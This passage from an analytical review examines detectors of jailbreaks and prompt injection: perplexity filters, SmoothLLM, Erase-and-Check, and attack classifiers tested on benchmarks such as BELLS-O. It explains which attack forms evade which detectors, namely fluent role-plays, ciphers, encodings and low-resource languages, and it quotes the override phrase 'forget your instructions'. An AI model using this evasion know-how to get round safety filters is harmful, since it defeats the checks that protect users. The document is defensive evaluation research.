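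BET's benign prompts are even less varied, since all 836 wrap the same sentence. The smaller version of Llama Prompt Guard 2 flagged 50.5% of them, but only 11.8% and 16.7% of those in two other jailbreak sets. Its average false-positive rate across the three sets, 26.3%, therefore depends heavily on how it handles that one sentence.

### Ablation, attribution and probing

Input ablation is one of the more direct ways to examine the causes of a verdict. Researchers remove part of an input and check whether the verdict changes. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, ran five detectors on 113 benign prompts containing words common in injection attacks, then removed those words and ran the detectors again. They also ran the detectors on a separate set of ordinary benign prompts.

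| Benign prompts flagged | Ordinary set | Prompts with trigger words | Same prompts, trigger words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Comparing detection rates between different sets of prompts is misleading. Lakera Guard's detection rate was 49.4 percentage points higher on the trigger prompts than on the ordinary ones, but removing the trigger words lowered it by only about 11 points. Most of the difference must come from something else about those prompts. For ProtectAI's detector, the trigger words account for 30 of the 40 points. Li and colleagues write that a single trigger word raises refusals by 40–50%, but that figure comes from comparing the two sets, and none of the five matched comparisons shows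 an effect that large.

Ablation can show that a word mattered without showing why. Removing a word may also leave an awkward sentence, which the detector could respond to instead. For tests that insert words, a good check is to insert a neutral technical word of similar length and the same part of speech. Li and colleagues designed this check and report that the neutral words did not raise refusals as trigger words did. Deepset's detector flagged about 87% of the prompts with or without the trigger words, so the experiment provides almost no evidence of what it does use.

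Attribution estimates how much each word or internal feature contributed to a detector's verdict. For a simple detector, the learned weights provide this information. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) examined a word-weighting classifier that looks for successful jailbreaks in a model's answers. The phrases that counted most towards a positive verdict included "start by" and "here are", which are just as common in harmless text such as recipes. Another heavily weighted item, "url_0", seems to be an artifact of data preparation.

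With more complex detectors, attribution methods can only estimate each word's influence, and the estimates are hard to check. *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) scored several of these methods by whether the 20 words they ranked highest included the harmful request inside a jailbreak. LIME, a widely used method, found 89% of the request's words in GCG prompts and 49% in prompts from DAN, a family of long role-play templates. Prompt length affects these scores, so the lower figure doesn't establish that the detector responded more to the wrapper in the DAN prompts. A GCG prompt is short, so 20 words chosen at random would include much of the request, but in a long template they would include very little. LIME may also work less well on long prompts.

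Similarly, a high attribution score does not prove that an internal feature controls a model's behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found that a feature near the end of a model's processing could have a high score even though changing it did not control the behaviour in question. In two examples from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of a chatbot's internal features, however, attribution scores had a correlation of about 0.81 with the effects of removing the features.

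In probing, researchers train a second classifier to predict a property of the input from a model's internal activations. Fomin used a probe to predict which of the 18 datasets a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time. A detector could therefore have used this information, but the probe's success doesn't show that it did. To test this, he removed the 16 directions in the activations that best predicted the dataset and retrained the detector. Its performance on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 points, while removing random directions had almost no effect. The detector seems to have used something in those directions, but the fall also suggests that they contained information about harm.

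Fomin also looked for individual features whose weight in the detector depended on whether a particular dataset was in the training data. By his main criterion, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features were such shortcuts. Removing all 14 changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features carried much of the same information. He therefore does not claim that these shortcuts caused the drop on unfamiliar datasets. This redundancy complicates any ablation, since a detector may use a signal even if removing one source of it does not change the output.

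## Statistical oddity as a signal

The crudest signal a detector can use is that a text looks unlike ordinary writing. A detector that relies on it needs no examples of past attacks and doesn't have to interpret the request. In the tablecloth examples, it should respond to the nonsense suffix and the altered spelling but not to the butler's scene, which is ordinary prose. The usual measure of oddity is perplexity.

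### Calculating perplexity

A language model processes a text one token at a time and, at each step, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Perplexity combines the probabilities of the tokens that actually appear. For a text of t tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₜ, each conditional on the tokens before it,

PPL = exp[−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₜ) / t]

Perplexity equals one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens. A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

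Suppose a request has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.05. Its perplexity is 1/0.05, or 20. An attacker then appends ten nonsense tokens, each with a probability of 0.00001. The suffix alone has a perplexity of 100,000, but averaging over all 30 tokens gives only about 342 for the whole prompt. If the request had 200 such tokens instead of 20, the same suffix would raise the perplexity from 20 to just 30.

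To avoid this dilution, some filters score short windows of the text separately and flag the prompt if any window exceeds the threshold.

| Prompt (invented) | Perplexity of the whole | Highest perplexity of any ten-token window |
|---|---|---|
| 20 ordinary tokens | 20 | 20 |
| 20 ordinary tokens, then 10 nonsense tokens | 342 | 100,000 |
| 200 ordinary tokens, then 10 nonsense tokens | 30 | 100,000 |

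*Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* goes further and scores individual tokens. With any such method, a long benign prompt has many windows, so a single formula or unusual surname may trigger the filter.

A threshold is also specific to the language model that computes the probabilities. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that perplexities from different models are not comparable. A limit of 1,000 may therefore be stricter with one model than with another.

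### Machine-made suffixes and fluent prompts

The best results for perplexity come from 2023 and concern GCG's nonsense suffixes. In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) generated 1,407 GCG prompts and scored them with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000.

Some of the prompts still ended in the 20 exclamation marks that the search starts with, and these prompts had perplexities below 18. Perplexity measures how hard text is to predict, and after the first few exclamation marks the next one is easy to predict. Meaningless, repetitive text can therefore have a lower perplexity than ordinary prose.

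Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested one perplexity filter on whole prompts and another on ten-token windows, using five models to compute the perplexity. They set each threshold at the highest value in a set of plainly worded harmful requests. No more than 1% of the GCG prompts got past either filter with any of the models. But the whole-prompt filter flagged 6.3% of ordinary instructions on average, and the windowed filter flagged 8.9%, with a range of 2.5% to 16.2% depending on the model. Jain and colleagues consider it untenable to discard about one in ten benign requests, though they suggest that a system could pass flagged prompts on to other defences.

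They also changed the search to penalise high perplexity. The search struggled to keep perplexity low and still break the model, and as the penalty increased, the attack soon worked less often than a plain request. That finding applies to the search methods of 2023. According to *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, many later attack methods implicitly enforce fluency. One, AutoDAN, evolves fairly natural prompts by repeated mutation and selection. Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, found that perplexity separated AutoDAN prompts from benign ones with an AUC between 0.70 and 0.82, depending on the model under attack. A filter with those scores would miss many attacks at any tolerable false-positive rate.

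Perplexity does no better than chance at detecting handwritten jailbreaks. Chen and colleagues tested it on a group of handwritten prompts that set a model's instruction-following against its safety training, and the AUC was between 0.49 and 0.53. Alon and Kamfonas tested a classifier that combined perplexity with prompt length, and it caught 355 of 359 GCG attacks but none of the 23 handwritten ones. The filter that Wang and colleagues ran on 1,000 jailbreaks from the internet, described earlier, flagged none of them.

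### Defences against a short, fragile attack

SmoothLLM and Erase-and-Check do not compute perplexity, but they rely on a related assumption, that the attack sits in a short stretch of the prompt. SmoothLLM also assumes that small changes to that stretch break the attack. Pratap and colleagues set out the mathematical guarantees of both methods in their audit.

SmoothLLM makes several copies of the prompt and changes random characters in each. The model answers every copy, and the defence uses the majority result. Its theoretical guarantee covers "k-unstable" suffixes, meaning that the jailbreak fails once at least k characters of the suffix change. If the random changes break the attack in any one copy with probability α, the defence's chance of success is the binomial probability that the attack fails in at least half of the copies. With ten copies, the defence succeeds 99.4% of the time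 when α is 0.8 and 0.2% of the time when α is 0.1.

GCG suffixes are fragile enough for this to work. In the original SmoothLLM experiments, changing 10% of the characters reduced their attack success rate to below 1%. A fluent prompt is much less fragile. If one letter in ten of the butler's scene were wrong, the model could still follow it. In that case α is close to zero and the formula gives no guarantee. The model may still refuse, but only because of its own training.

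Erase-and-Check deletes the last token of the prompt, then the last two, and so on, up to d tokens. A filter checks each version for harm, and the defence flags the prompt if the filter flags any version. If an attacker appends at most d tokens to a plain harmful request, one of the shortened versions is exactly that request. The detection rate on such attacks therefore can't be lower than the filter's detection rate on plain requests. For the original paper's two filters, the guaranteed rates were 92% and 99%.

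This guarantee requires the prompt to be a plain request followed by a removable suffix, but the suffix doesn't have to look odd. Deleting the end of a role-play usually leaves the beginning of a role-play, so the shortened versions may not include a request that the filter would recognise. The filter might still flag one of them, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

### An audit with fluent prompts

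Pratap and colleagues tested these defences on 100 fluent jailbreaks. They took the prompts from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit and Discord, and added some of their own. They ran the prompts on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters and used a content guard, Llama Guard 3, to label the answers. Three people checked a subset of the labels.

The audit's best feature is that Pratap and colleagues fixed their predictions before they looked at the data. For each defence, they identified the underlying assumption and worked out what results to expect if fluent prompts violated it. They predicted that a perplexity filter would detect almost nothing at any threshold, and that the attack success rate against Erase-and-Check would stay the same however much of the prompt the defence deleted.

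Both predictions were correct. The perplexity filter flagged none of the 3,000 records. With Erase-and-Check, the average attack success rate was 13.16% whether the defence deleted 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt. The audit also covered two defences that rewrite prompts and a monitor for whole conversations.

| Attack success rate | No defence | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-Check | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
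| Granite 4.1 | 56% | 49% | 43% | 52% |
| Phi-4 | 24% | 38% | 20% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% | 11% | 1.2% |
| Gemma 4 | 0% | 0% | 4% | 5% |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 13.33% | 15.17% | 13.16% | 11.53% |

The 3,000 records contain at most 100 independent results, because they combine 100 prompts with six target models and five thresholds. A prompt's perplexity under a fixed reference model does not depend on the target model, and a prompt that stays below the lowest threshold also stays below the other four. Zero detections in 100 independent results would be compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 3%.

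The zero result also comes partly from the study's design, because Pratap and colleagues' definition of a semantic jailbreak requires ordinary perplexity. They conclude that the attacks scored at or below the benign range, so no perplexity threshold could separate them from benign prompts, but they published no perplexity values and ran no benign prompts.

Pratap and colleagues also used a different filter from the one Alon and Kamfonas tested. Theirs is a ratio detector with a ten-token window and thresholds from 2 to 10, whereas Alon and Kamfonas used a fixed limit of about 1,000 and a classifier that included length. Pratap and colleagues also write that a "token-ratio heuristic" filtered 803 of the records without any score above the threshold, which is hard to reconcile with a filter that never triggered.

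Still, the conclusion that perplexity misses fluent jailbreaks is almost certainly right, because the three earlier tests on handwritten prompts had the same result with other filters. The audit's main contribution is showing this for a newer collection of prompts.

Its attack success rates are harder to trust. A filter that blocks nothing cannot change how often attacks succeed, yet the average was 11.53% with the silent filter and 13.33% without it. Blocking those 803 records might explain a lower rate, but not Gemma's rise from 0% to 5%. At least some of the change must come from differences between runs, either in the models' answers or in the labels.

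A gap of 1.8 points in the average could easily be due to chance. Phi-4's drop from 24% to 11% is larger than chance would usually produce with 100 prompts, so the runs may have differed in some way that Pratap and colleagues did not report. Their most striking claim is that SmoothLLM made Phi-4 less safe by raising its attack success rate from 24% to 38%, an increase for which they give a p-value of about 0.03. But the same model's rate fell by 13 points under a filter that detected nothing, so a 14-point increase is weak evidence that SmoothLLM did harm.

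The rate for Erase-and-Check is the same at all three depths and corresponds to 79 successes in 600 at each. If the models had generated new answers at each depth, the totals would probably have varied a little, as they did elsewhere in the audit. The three depths may therefore share one set of answers, in which case the result shows only that the defence's verdicts did not depend on depth.

The defence deletes text only from the end of a prompt, so a request in the first half would survive even when half of the text is deleted. Pratap and colleagues found that deleting this much changed nothing, but they go too far in inferring that no continuous stretch of the prompts carries the attack.

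The breakdown of outcomes is also puzzling. In 283 records, every shortened version counted as unsafe, yet 91 of these records are listed as jailbreaks that the defence missed. Under the published rule, one flagged version is enough to block a prompt. Perhaps "unsafe" here describes the model's answers rather than the filter's verdicts. The guarantee still doesn't cover fluent prompts, whatever the measured rates are, because of what the theorem assumes.

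### Odd-looking attacks and odd-looking ordinary text

Some obfuscated attacks are highly predictable, so perplexity detects them poorly. Chen and colleagues report that perplexity had an AUC of 0.007 with Llama-2-7B as the target and 0.027 with Vicuna-7B on one group of attacks that exploit kinds of input missing from safety training. An AUC this close to zero means that almost every attack was more predictable than almost every benign prompt. A filter that blocks high-perplexity prompts would have to block nearly all the benign ones before it caught many of these attacks.

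In *Broken-Token*, Zychlinski and Kainan (2025) found that perplexity did not clearly separate encoded prompts from ordinary ones, because the two sets of scores overlapped too much. They encoded each of about 20,000 ordinary English prompts in five ways: Base64 (a standard encoding of data as letters and digits), a Caesar cipher (which shifts each letter a fixed number of places), letter substitution, reversed text and binary. They measured perplexity with three small language models.

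Unreadable text can be predictable, and so have low perplexity, if it uses few symbols. In binary text, for example, the perplexity is 2 if each digit is a token and the model considers 0 and 1 equally likely.

Zychlinski and Kainan propose measuring the average number of characters per token instead. A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, gives common words and word parts a token of their own. Encoded text contains few of these strings, so the tokenizer splits it into shorter pieces. In one of their examples, a passage of 613 characters takes 128 tokens in plain English and 294 in a Caesar cipher, using the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o. That is 4.8 characters per token for the plain version and 2.1 for the cipher. Their chosen threshold, 2.92, falls between the two.

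With four tokenizers, this count distinguished each of the five encodings from plain text with at least 99.1% accuracy. Zychlinski and Kainan, of the software company JFrog, were testing their own method and appear to have chosen the thresholds on the same prompts they used to measure accuracy. The encoded prompts were ordinary, so most of these detections would be false alarms if the aim were to detect harmful requests. An operator has to decide separately whether encoding is reason enough to block a request.

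Measuring characters per token also misclassifies some languages as codes. Chinese and Arabic have few characters per token, so Zychlinski and Kainan added a second tokenizer, GPT-2's, to recognise them. It often needs more than one token for a single Chinese character, which makes such text identifiable. A rare language in the Latin alphabet, such as Zulu, would lack that pattern. If the main tokenizer had been trained on little Zulu, it might split a Zulu version of the tablecloth question into pieces almost as short as those of a cipher.

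Benign text can also have high perplexity. Alon and Kamfonas scored about 175,000 ordinary prompts from seven sources, and some had perplexity ten times that of the GCG attacks. The high scores were mostly for single words and short phrases, especially those with non-English words, mathematics, program code, misspellings or unusual symbols. They do not give separate false-positive rates for code or for any language, so it's unclear how often a filter would block prompts that contain code or are written in a language such as Zulu.

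One odd token has the greatest effect in a short text, because there is little else to average it with. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives three sentences with their GPT-2 perplexities:

| Sentence | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| This film is good | 136.60 |
| This film is bad | 237.38 |
| This film is goodd | 1,044.97 |

Reversing the sentence's meaning adds about 100 to its perplexity, while doubling one letter adds about 900 and takes it past the threshold of 1,000.

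Alon and Kamfonas reduced this problem by adding length as a second feature. A GCG prompt contains a whole request and a long suffix, whereas many of the oddest benign prompts had only a few words. Their classifier could therefore flag high perplexity only at the lengths typical of GCG prompts. This approach is closely fitted to one attack method, and it would give less protection against false flags to a user who pastes in a page of code of about the same length.

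A threshold chosen to limit false alarms may also fail to limit them. In *DecipherGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) applied ten kinds of attack, including role-plays, ciphers and translation into Zulu, to 1,879 harmful requests. They set a perplexity threshold of 106, using a method meant to keep the false-positive rate around 1%. The filter caught 28.67% of the resulting 18,790 jailbreaks.

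They also report a combined score of 45.83% for the filter, which is the square root of the product of the detection rate and one minus the false-positive rate. This score and the detection rate imply that the filter flagged about 27% of the test's 2,000 safe prompts, which were all ordinary instructions. If so, the filter was hardly more likely to flag a jailbreak than a harmless request.

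## Attack form as a signal

A detector can also learn what earlier attacks looked like. This works because people reuse attacks. When someone posts a role-play that worked, others paste their own requests into it. A detector that recognises the butler role-play could catch any harmful request inside it without interpreting the request. It would also flag the question about red wine, and it would miss harmful requests made outside the role-play.

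The BELLS benchmark showed that some detectors miss plain harmful requests. Its successor, BELLS-O, tested how often detectors flag harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers.

### Known jailbreaks and plain requests

Mariaccia and colleagues tested six generalist models and five specialised products for BELLS in early 2025. Two of the products, ProtectAI's LLM Guard and the first version of Meta's Prompt Guard, are built to recognise jailbreaks and injections. A third product, NVIDIA's NeMo, passes the prompt to GPT-3.5 with a detailed instruction, so it works more like a generalist. The test set included 330 plain harmful requests, 330 plain benign ones and 4,165 jailbreaks with a harmful purpose.

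The paper's main table has one column for detection and another for "adversarial" detection, and the headings are almost certainly swapped. Lakera Guard, a commercial product, has 66.5% in the "adversarial" column, but that is also its average detection rate in a separate table, which covers plain harmful requests in eleven categories of harm. For ten of the eleven detectors, the average across those categories is closer to the "adversarial" column than to the other. The paper's text also suggests a swap, since it describes products that recognise known jailbreaks but catch almost no plain harmful requests. The appendix has no corrected table, and the benchmark's overall score can't show which heading is right because it weights the two columns equally.

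With the headings exchanged, the results are:

| Inputs flagged | Plain harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Plain benign requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% |
| LangKit | 23.6% | 54.9% | 6.3% |
| Lakera Guard | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% |
| NeMo | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% |
| GPT-4 | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% |

LLM Guard detected four-fifths of the jailbreaks but almost none of the plain harmful requests. It detected no plain requests in nine of the eleven categories of harm, including weapons of mass destruction and physical violence, and Prompt Guard detected none in six categories. GPT-4 detected harmful requests equally well with and without a jailbreak wrapper, though it may have had a slight advantage because Mariaccia and colleagues first labelled the dataset with it.

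The jailbreak rates mostly measure how well detectors recognize templates. Of the 4,165 jailbreaks, 3,557 are narrative templates, 548 alter the text's characters and 60 come from PAIR. Mariaccia and colleagues partly corrected for this imbalance by giving the three families weights of about 0.70, 0.19 and 0.11. A detector that caught every narrative and PAIR attack but no altered text would therefore score about 81%. LLM Guard's score of 79.9% is close to that, and they report that LLM Guard fails on simple transformations such as Base64.

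The overall BELLS score overstates how well a detector of this kind performs. Half of the score depends on not flagging plain benign requests. LLM Guard never flags them, which accounts for 0.50 of its total of 0.70. A program that flagged nothing would also score 0.50.

Mariaccia and colleagues also tested benign requests in jailbreak wrappers, but excluded them from the score because they thought it was unclear how a detector should treat such requests. They report that LLM Guard and Prompt Guard had high false-positive rates, especially on adversarial prompts. Both detectors flagged almost no plain benign requests, so the false positives must come mainly from the wrapped ones.

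### Benign requests in the same wrappers

BELLS-O, by Waibl and colleagues, includes wrapped benign requests in its main results and counts any flag on them as a false alarm. It ran the jailbreak tests on 19 of its 33 detectors, five of them dedicated attack detectors and 14 generalists. Most specialised detectors were tested only on the main task they were built for, so there are no jailbreak results for content guards such as Qwen3Guard. The results therefore compare small classifiers trained on attacks with general models asked about harm, and can't show how a small classifier trained on harm would have done.

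The tests use four datasets with 17,104 harmful prompts and 1,945 benign ones in all. The datasets are the in-house set, BET, WildJailbreak and In-the-Wild, which has 1,364 jailbreaks collected from public sources. Each detector's overall detection rate is the unweighted average of its rates on the four. The false-positive rate is an average over only three, because Waibl and colleagues left out the ordinary prompts in In-the-Wild, which they could not be sure were benign.

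Lakera Guard had the highest average detection rate, 95.3%, but it also flagged 81.9% of the benign prompts. GPT-5.2 came second with 90.5% and flagged 15.9% of them. The median false-positive rate was 50.4% for the dedicated detectors and 14.2% for the generalists.

The in-house set allows the most direct comparison because Waibl and colleagues applied the same nine procedures to 620 harmful and 100 benign requests. The overall rates for the two versions of Llama Prompt Guard 2 and for Ministral 3B, a small general-purpose model, can be calculated from their results for each technique.

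| In-house set | Harmful requests flagged | Benign requests flagged | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 53.5% | 52.3% | 1.2 |
| LLM Guard | 55.7% | 56.6% | −0.9 |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 17.6% | 12.9% | 4.7 |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller version | 14.3% | 11.8% | 2.5 |
| Lakera Guard | 85.7% | 53.6% | 32.1 |
| Ministral 3B | 74.8% | 40.7% | 34.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.4% | 7.8% | 76.6 |

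A difference near zero means that a flag provides almost no information about whether the request is harmful. Suppose a share π of wrapped prompts is harmful, and the detector flags a share D of the harmful ones and F of the benign ones. The share of flagged prompts that are harmful is then

πD / [πD + (1 − π)F]

If D equals F, this expression reduces to π, so a flagged prompt is no more likely to be harmful than any other wrapped prompt. If one in ten wrapped prompts were harmful, 10.2% of the prompts PIGuard flags would be harmful, compared with 15% for Lakera Guard and 55% for GPT-5.2.

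The differences for PIGuard and LLM Guard are uncertain by about 3.5 points either way, mostly because the set has only 899 benign prompts. The results are compatible with a slight average response to harm, but not a large one. Even with an average near zero, the difference could be positive for some wrappers and negative for others.

A detector that flagged half of all prompts at random would also have a difference of zero, so to show that the wrapper matters, we need to know how the same detectors treat plain requests. BELLS includes results on plain requests for LLM Guard, and the content-moderation part of BELLS-O includes them for Lakera Guard and GPT-5.2.

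| Inputs flagged | Harmful, plain | Harmful, wrapped | Benign, plain | Benign, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | 0.2% | 55.7% | 0.0% | 56.6% |
| Lakera Guard | 89.6% | 85.7% | 20.3% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 89.5% | 84.4% | 0.3% | 7.8% |

LLM Guard's results closely resemble those of the imaginary form matcher described earlier. Adding a wrapper raises its flag rate by more than 55 percentage points for both harmful and benign requests, while whether the request is harmful makes almost no difference. The plain and wrapped rates come from different benchmarks, so the requests differ and the software may have changed between tests, but these differences could hardly produce an effect this large.

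Lakera Guard seems to respond to both harm and the attack wrapper. Its flag rate is 69 points higher for harmful requests than for benign ones when the requests are plain, and 32 points higher when they are wrapped. Wrapping benign requests raises their flag rate by 33 points. GPT-5.2 responds mainly to harm.

The wrappers are not always identical for harmful and benign requests. Each psychological attack, for instance, has a newly written scenario, which may contain alarming material of its own. Even a detector that understands the prompt could flag that material. The markup wrapper can contain explicit commands to ignore safety training and carry out the request. These two kinds of wrapper account for 67 of GPT-5.2's 70 false alarms.

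### More layers, more flags

BET's prompts have different numbers of modifications, which provides another way to separate the effects of form and harm. If a detector responds to attack form, adding modifications should raise its flag rate on harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

| Median share flagged in BET | One modification | Two | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated detectors, harmful | 58.9% | 64.1% | 78.8% |
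| Dedicated detectors, benign | 51.7% | 58.4% | 76.6% |
| Generalists, harmful | 85.3% | 88.6% | 88.5% |
| Generalists, benign | 2.8% | 5.6% | 23.2% |

The dedicated detectors' flagging rates for harmful and benign prompts rise together and are only two points apart at the top level. PIGuard's rates are even closer. It flagged 68.2% of harmful prompts and 70.3% of benign ones with a single modification, and about 95% of each with three or more.

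The generalists' detection rate hardly changes, but their false-positive rate rises from 2.8% to 23.2%, so form affects them too. Several layers of fiction and encoding might look suspicious in themselves, or might make the harmless sentence hard to find. All of BET's benign prompts wrap the same sentence, so the exact rates could be quite different with another sentence.

Comparisons within model families also suggest that generalists differ in how strongly they respond to a prompt's form. In five of six pairs, the newer or larger model flagged fewer benign prompts in the jailbreak tests. For example, Ministral 14B's false-positive rate was almost 20 percentage points lower than Ministral 3B's, and its detection rate was about six points lower. Waibl and colleagues conclude that greater capability reduces false alarms but does not reduce missed attacks.

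Some of this reduction may reflect a general drop in flagging. GPT-5.4's flag rate was 3.4 points lower than GPT-5.2's on benign prompts but also 4.1 points lower on harmful ones, which looks more like a higher threshold than better discrimination. A higher threshold is a harder explanation to apply to the two Ministral models, because false alarms fell by three times as much as detection.

The rates for Anthropic's models partly reflect the safety classifiers that Anthropic runs alongside them. When a classifier stopped a request, Waibl and colleagues counted the stop as a harmful verdict. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an average false-positive rate of 14.4% with these stops included and 3.5% without them. Most of its apparent response to harmless wrappers therefore came from the classifiers rather than the model's own answers. An operator who used the model as a detector would still encounter the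 stops.

### Circulated prompts and new combinations

A detector that has learned only the form of past attacks should do best on attacks that have circulated widely. The larger version of Llama Prompt Guard 2 caught 93.1% of the In-the-Wild prompts, 54.3% of the harmful BET prompts and 17.6% of those in the in-house set. GPT-5.2 did better on BET (94.8%) than on In-the-Wild (84.2%).

Prompt Guard 2 may have learned the style of the circulated prompts, or some of the prompts themselves may have been in its training data. The detection rates are consistent with both explanations. The 93.1% has no matching false-positive rate, because the In-the-Wild set has no benign prompts. On BET, which does include benign prompts, the same detector flagged about 52% of them, almost as high a rate as for the harmful ones.

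Still, In-the-Wild is the only jailbreak set on which the dedicated detectors did better as a group than the generalists. Their median detection rate was 91.8%, compared with about 73% for the generalists, and four of the five dedicated detectors beat the best generalist. This advantage matters if many attackers copy prompts from the internet.

It may also come partly from the labels. Waibl and colleagues count every jailbreak in the collection as harmful, but a copied jailbreak can be a bare template with a space for the user's request. A generalist could reasonably classify such a template as harmless, and the test would count that as a miss. An attack detector avoids this problem because it is meant to detect the template itself.

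### How training teaches form

Developers probably do not intend a detector to ignore the request. Training reduces the detector's average error on labelled examples, and any feature that predicts the labels helps. In shortcut learning, a model relies on a feature that works in the training data but is not what its developers wanted it to learn.

Suppose a training set has 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts. The phrase "forget your instructions" appears in 900 of the attacks and ten of the harmless prompts. A detector that looks only for this phrase would classify 1,890 of the 2,000 examples correctly, or 94.5%. Training would then do little to favour a more complicated rule that depends on what the person wants.

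If we now add 500 harmless prompts that contain the phrase, the phrase rule gets all 500 wrong and its accuracy falls to 75.6%. Some of these prompts quote the phrase from a security manual, and in others a user tells a chatbot to forget her instructions about the first draft and start again. To do better, the detector has to use something other than the phrase. If the data contains too few of these look-alikes, a developer who measures accuracy on more data of the same kind will not notice the problem.

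A command's position can become a shortcut in the same way. In many prompt injections, the hostile command comes after a legitimate document. If harmless training examples rarely end with a command, the detector can learn to treat a late command as a sign of an attack. It may then flag a user who pastes in a long email and adds "Now translate this into French."

Training a detector on harmless prompts that share one surface feature with attacks may not stop it from relying on other features. PIGuard was designed to reduce overdefence (false alarms on harmless prompts), and it rarely flagged benign inputs in the injection tests. Yet it flagged more than half of the benign requests placed in the in-house jailbreak wrappers. The most likely explanation is that its training data included few harmless requests in similar wrappers.

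Li and Zhao argue that shortcut learning also explains the failures of models trained to resist prompt injection. These models learn from pairs of benign and malicious examples, much as separate detectors do. StruQ trains a model to use special markers to tell trusted instructions from other text. SecAlign trains it to prefer responses that ignore injected commands.

The harmless technical documents in the test include instructions for bypassing certificate checks while developing software. Mistral-7B with StruQ training refused 54.5% of the harmless documents and 18.0% of the attacks, which avoid trigger words like "bypass". A detector with those rates would be worse than one that ignored the request, because a text it flagged would be less likely than average to be an attack.

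The choice of test prompts may explain part of this reversal, as it may for the Llama results described earlier. There is also no version of the documents with the trigger words removed. The ablation by Li, Yu and colleagues did remove them, so it is better evidence that trigger words themselves cause false alarms.

Trigger words explain SecAlign's refusals less well. Llama-3-8B with SecAlign training refused 24.6% of the technical documents, while the version without it refused none. But the trained model also refused 47.4% of ordinary agent tasks at the first step, before it had received any outside text. A general tendency to refuse could therefore explain why it refused the documents.

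Li and Zhao also cite extreme variation in the defences' success against different kinds of attack as evidence of shortcuts, but most of their figures don't show such variation. For example, attacks on the SecAlign version of Llama-3-8B succeeded 73% of the time with social engineering, 81% with obfuscation and 75% with commands that override instructions. This eight-point spread is the same as the undefended model's.

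Li and Zhao found the large spread in Meta's own version of SecAlign, which they tested on a different set of categories. Attacks that told the model to drop its constraints succeeded 2.8% of the time, while direct requests succeeded 53.4% of the time. This resembles LLM Guard, which recognises attacks and misses plain requests. But Li and Zhao do not break down the untrained model's results in the same way, so the difference may have existed before the training.

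### A fair test for attack detectors

Developers of attack detectors could object that BELLS-O scores their products on detecting harm, although they built them to detect attacks. The generalist models had an advantage because their instruction matched the labels.

The objection is fair about false alarms, because if every prompt in the in-house set counts as an attack, no flag is a mistake. But by that definition, PIGuard caught 53% of the attacks, LLM Guard 56% and Lakera Guard 81%. PIGuard and LLM Guard therefore missed nearly half of the wrapped prompts.

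Meta could even argue that many of these wrappers are not attacks, because its criterion for Prompt Guard 2 requires an explicit attempt to override earlier instructions. Translating a prompt into Zulu or burying a question in a list doesn't meet that criterion. Prompt Guard 2 flagged only 17% of the wrapped prompts, and most of its flags were on markup and psychological scenarios, the wrappers most likely to contain instructions to disregard the model's rules. Its low detection rate may therefore partly reflect a narrow definition that the detector applies fairly well. An operator who relied on it to stop harmful requests would still let most of the wrapped ones through.

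Attack form is a more useful signal for detecting prompt injection, where even a harmless command can be an attack. On average across two public injection sets, PIGuard detected 92.1% of attacks and flagged 0.3% of benign inputs. Lakera Guard detected 95.6% of attacks but flagged 14.4% of benign inputs.

| Injections detected | deepset | Malignant |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 85.2% | 99.0% |
| Lakera Guard | 91.6% | 99.5% |
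| GPT-5.2 | 36.5% | 96.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 22.8% | 93.5% |

Nearly all of PIGuard's and Lakera Guard's lead over the generalists comes from the deepset collection. Waibl and colleagues point out that it mixes English and German and that many of its injections would do little harm, which puts generalists at a disadvantage when they are asked about harm. The collection has also been public since 2023, so some detectors may have trained on it.

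The other dedicated detectors did much worse on deepset, with LLM Guard at 40.3% and the smaller Prompt Guard 2 at 19.4%. Specialised training doesn't guarantee good results, even on injections. PIGuard's very low false-positive rate depends on the benign inputs used to test it, and security manuals that quote injections would be a harder test.

The dedicated detectors are also fast and cheap. PIGuard took about 0.03 seconds per prompt on all but the long In-the-Wild prompts, whereas GPT-5.2 averaged 1.25 seconds across the six datasets. PIGuard cost about 7 cents per 1,000 prompts, and GPT-5.2 cost about $1.05. An operator might therefore use PIGuard to choose which prompts to send to GPT-5.2.

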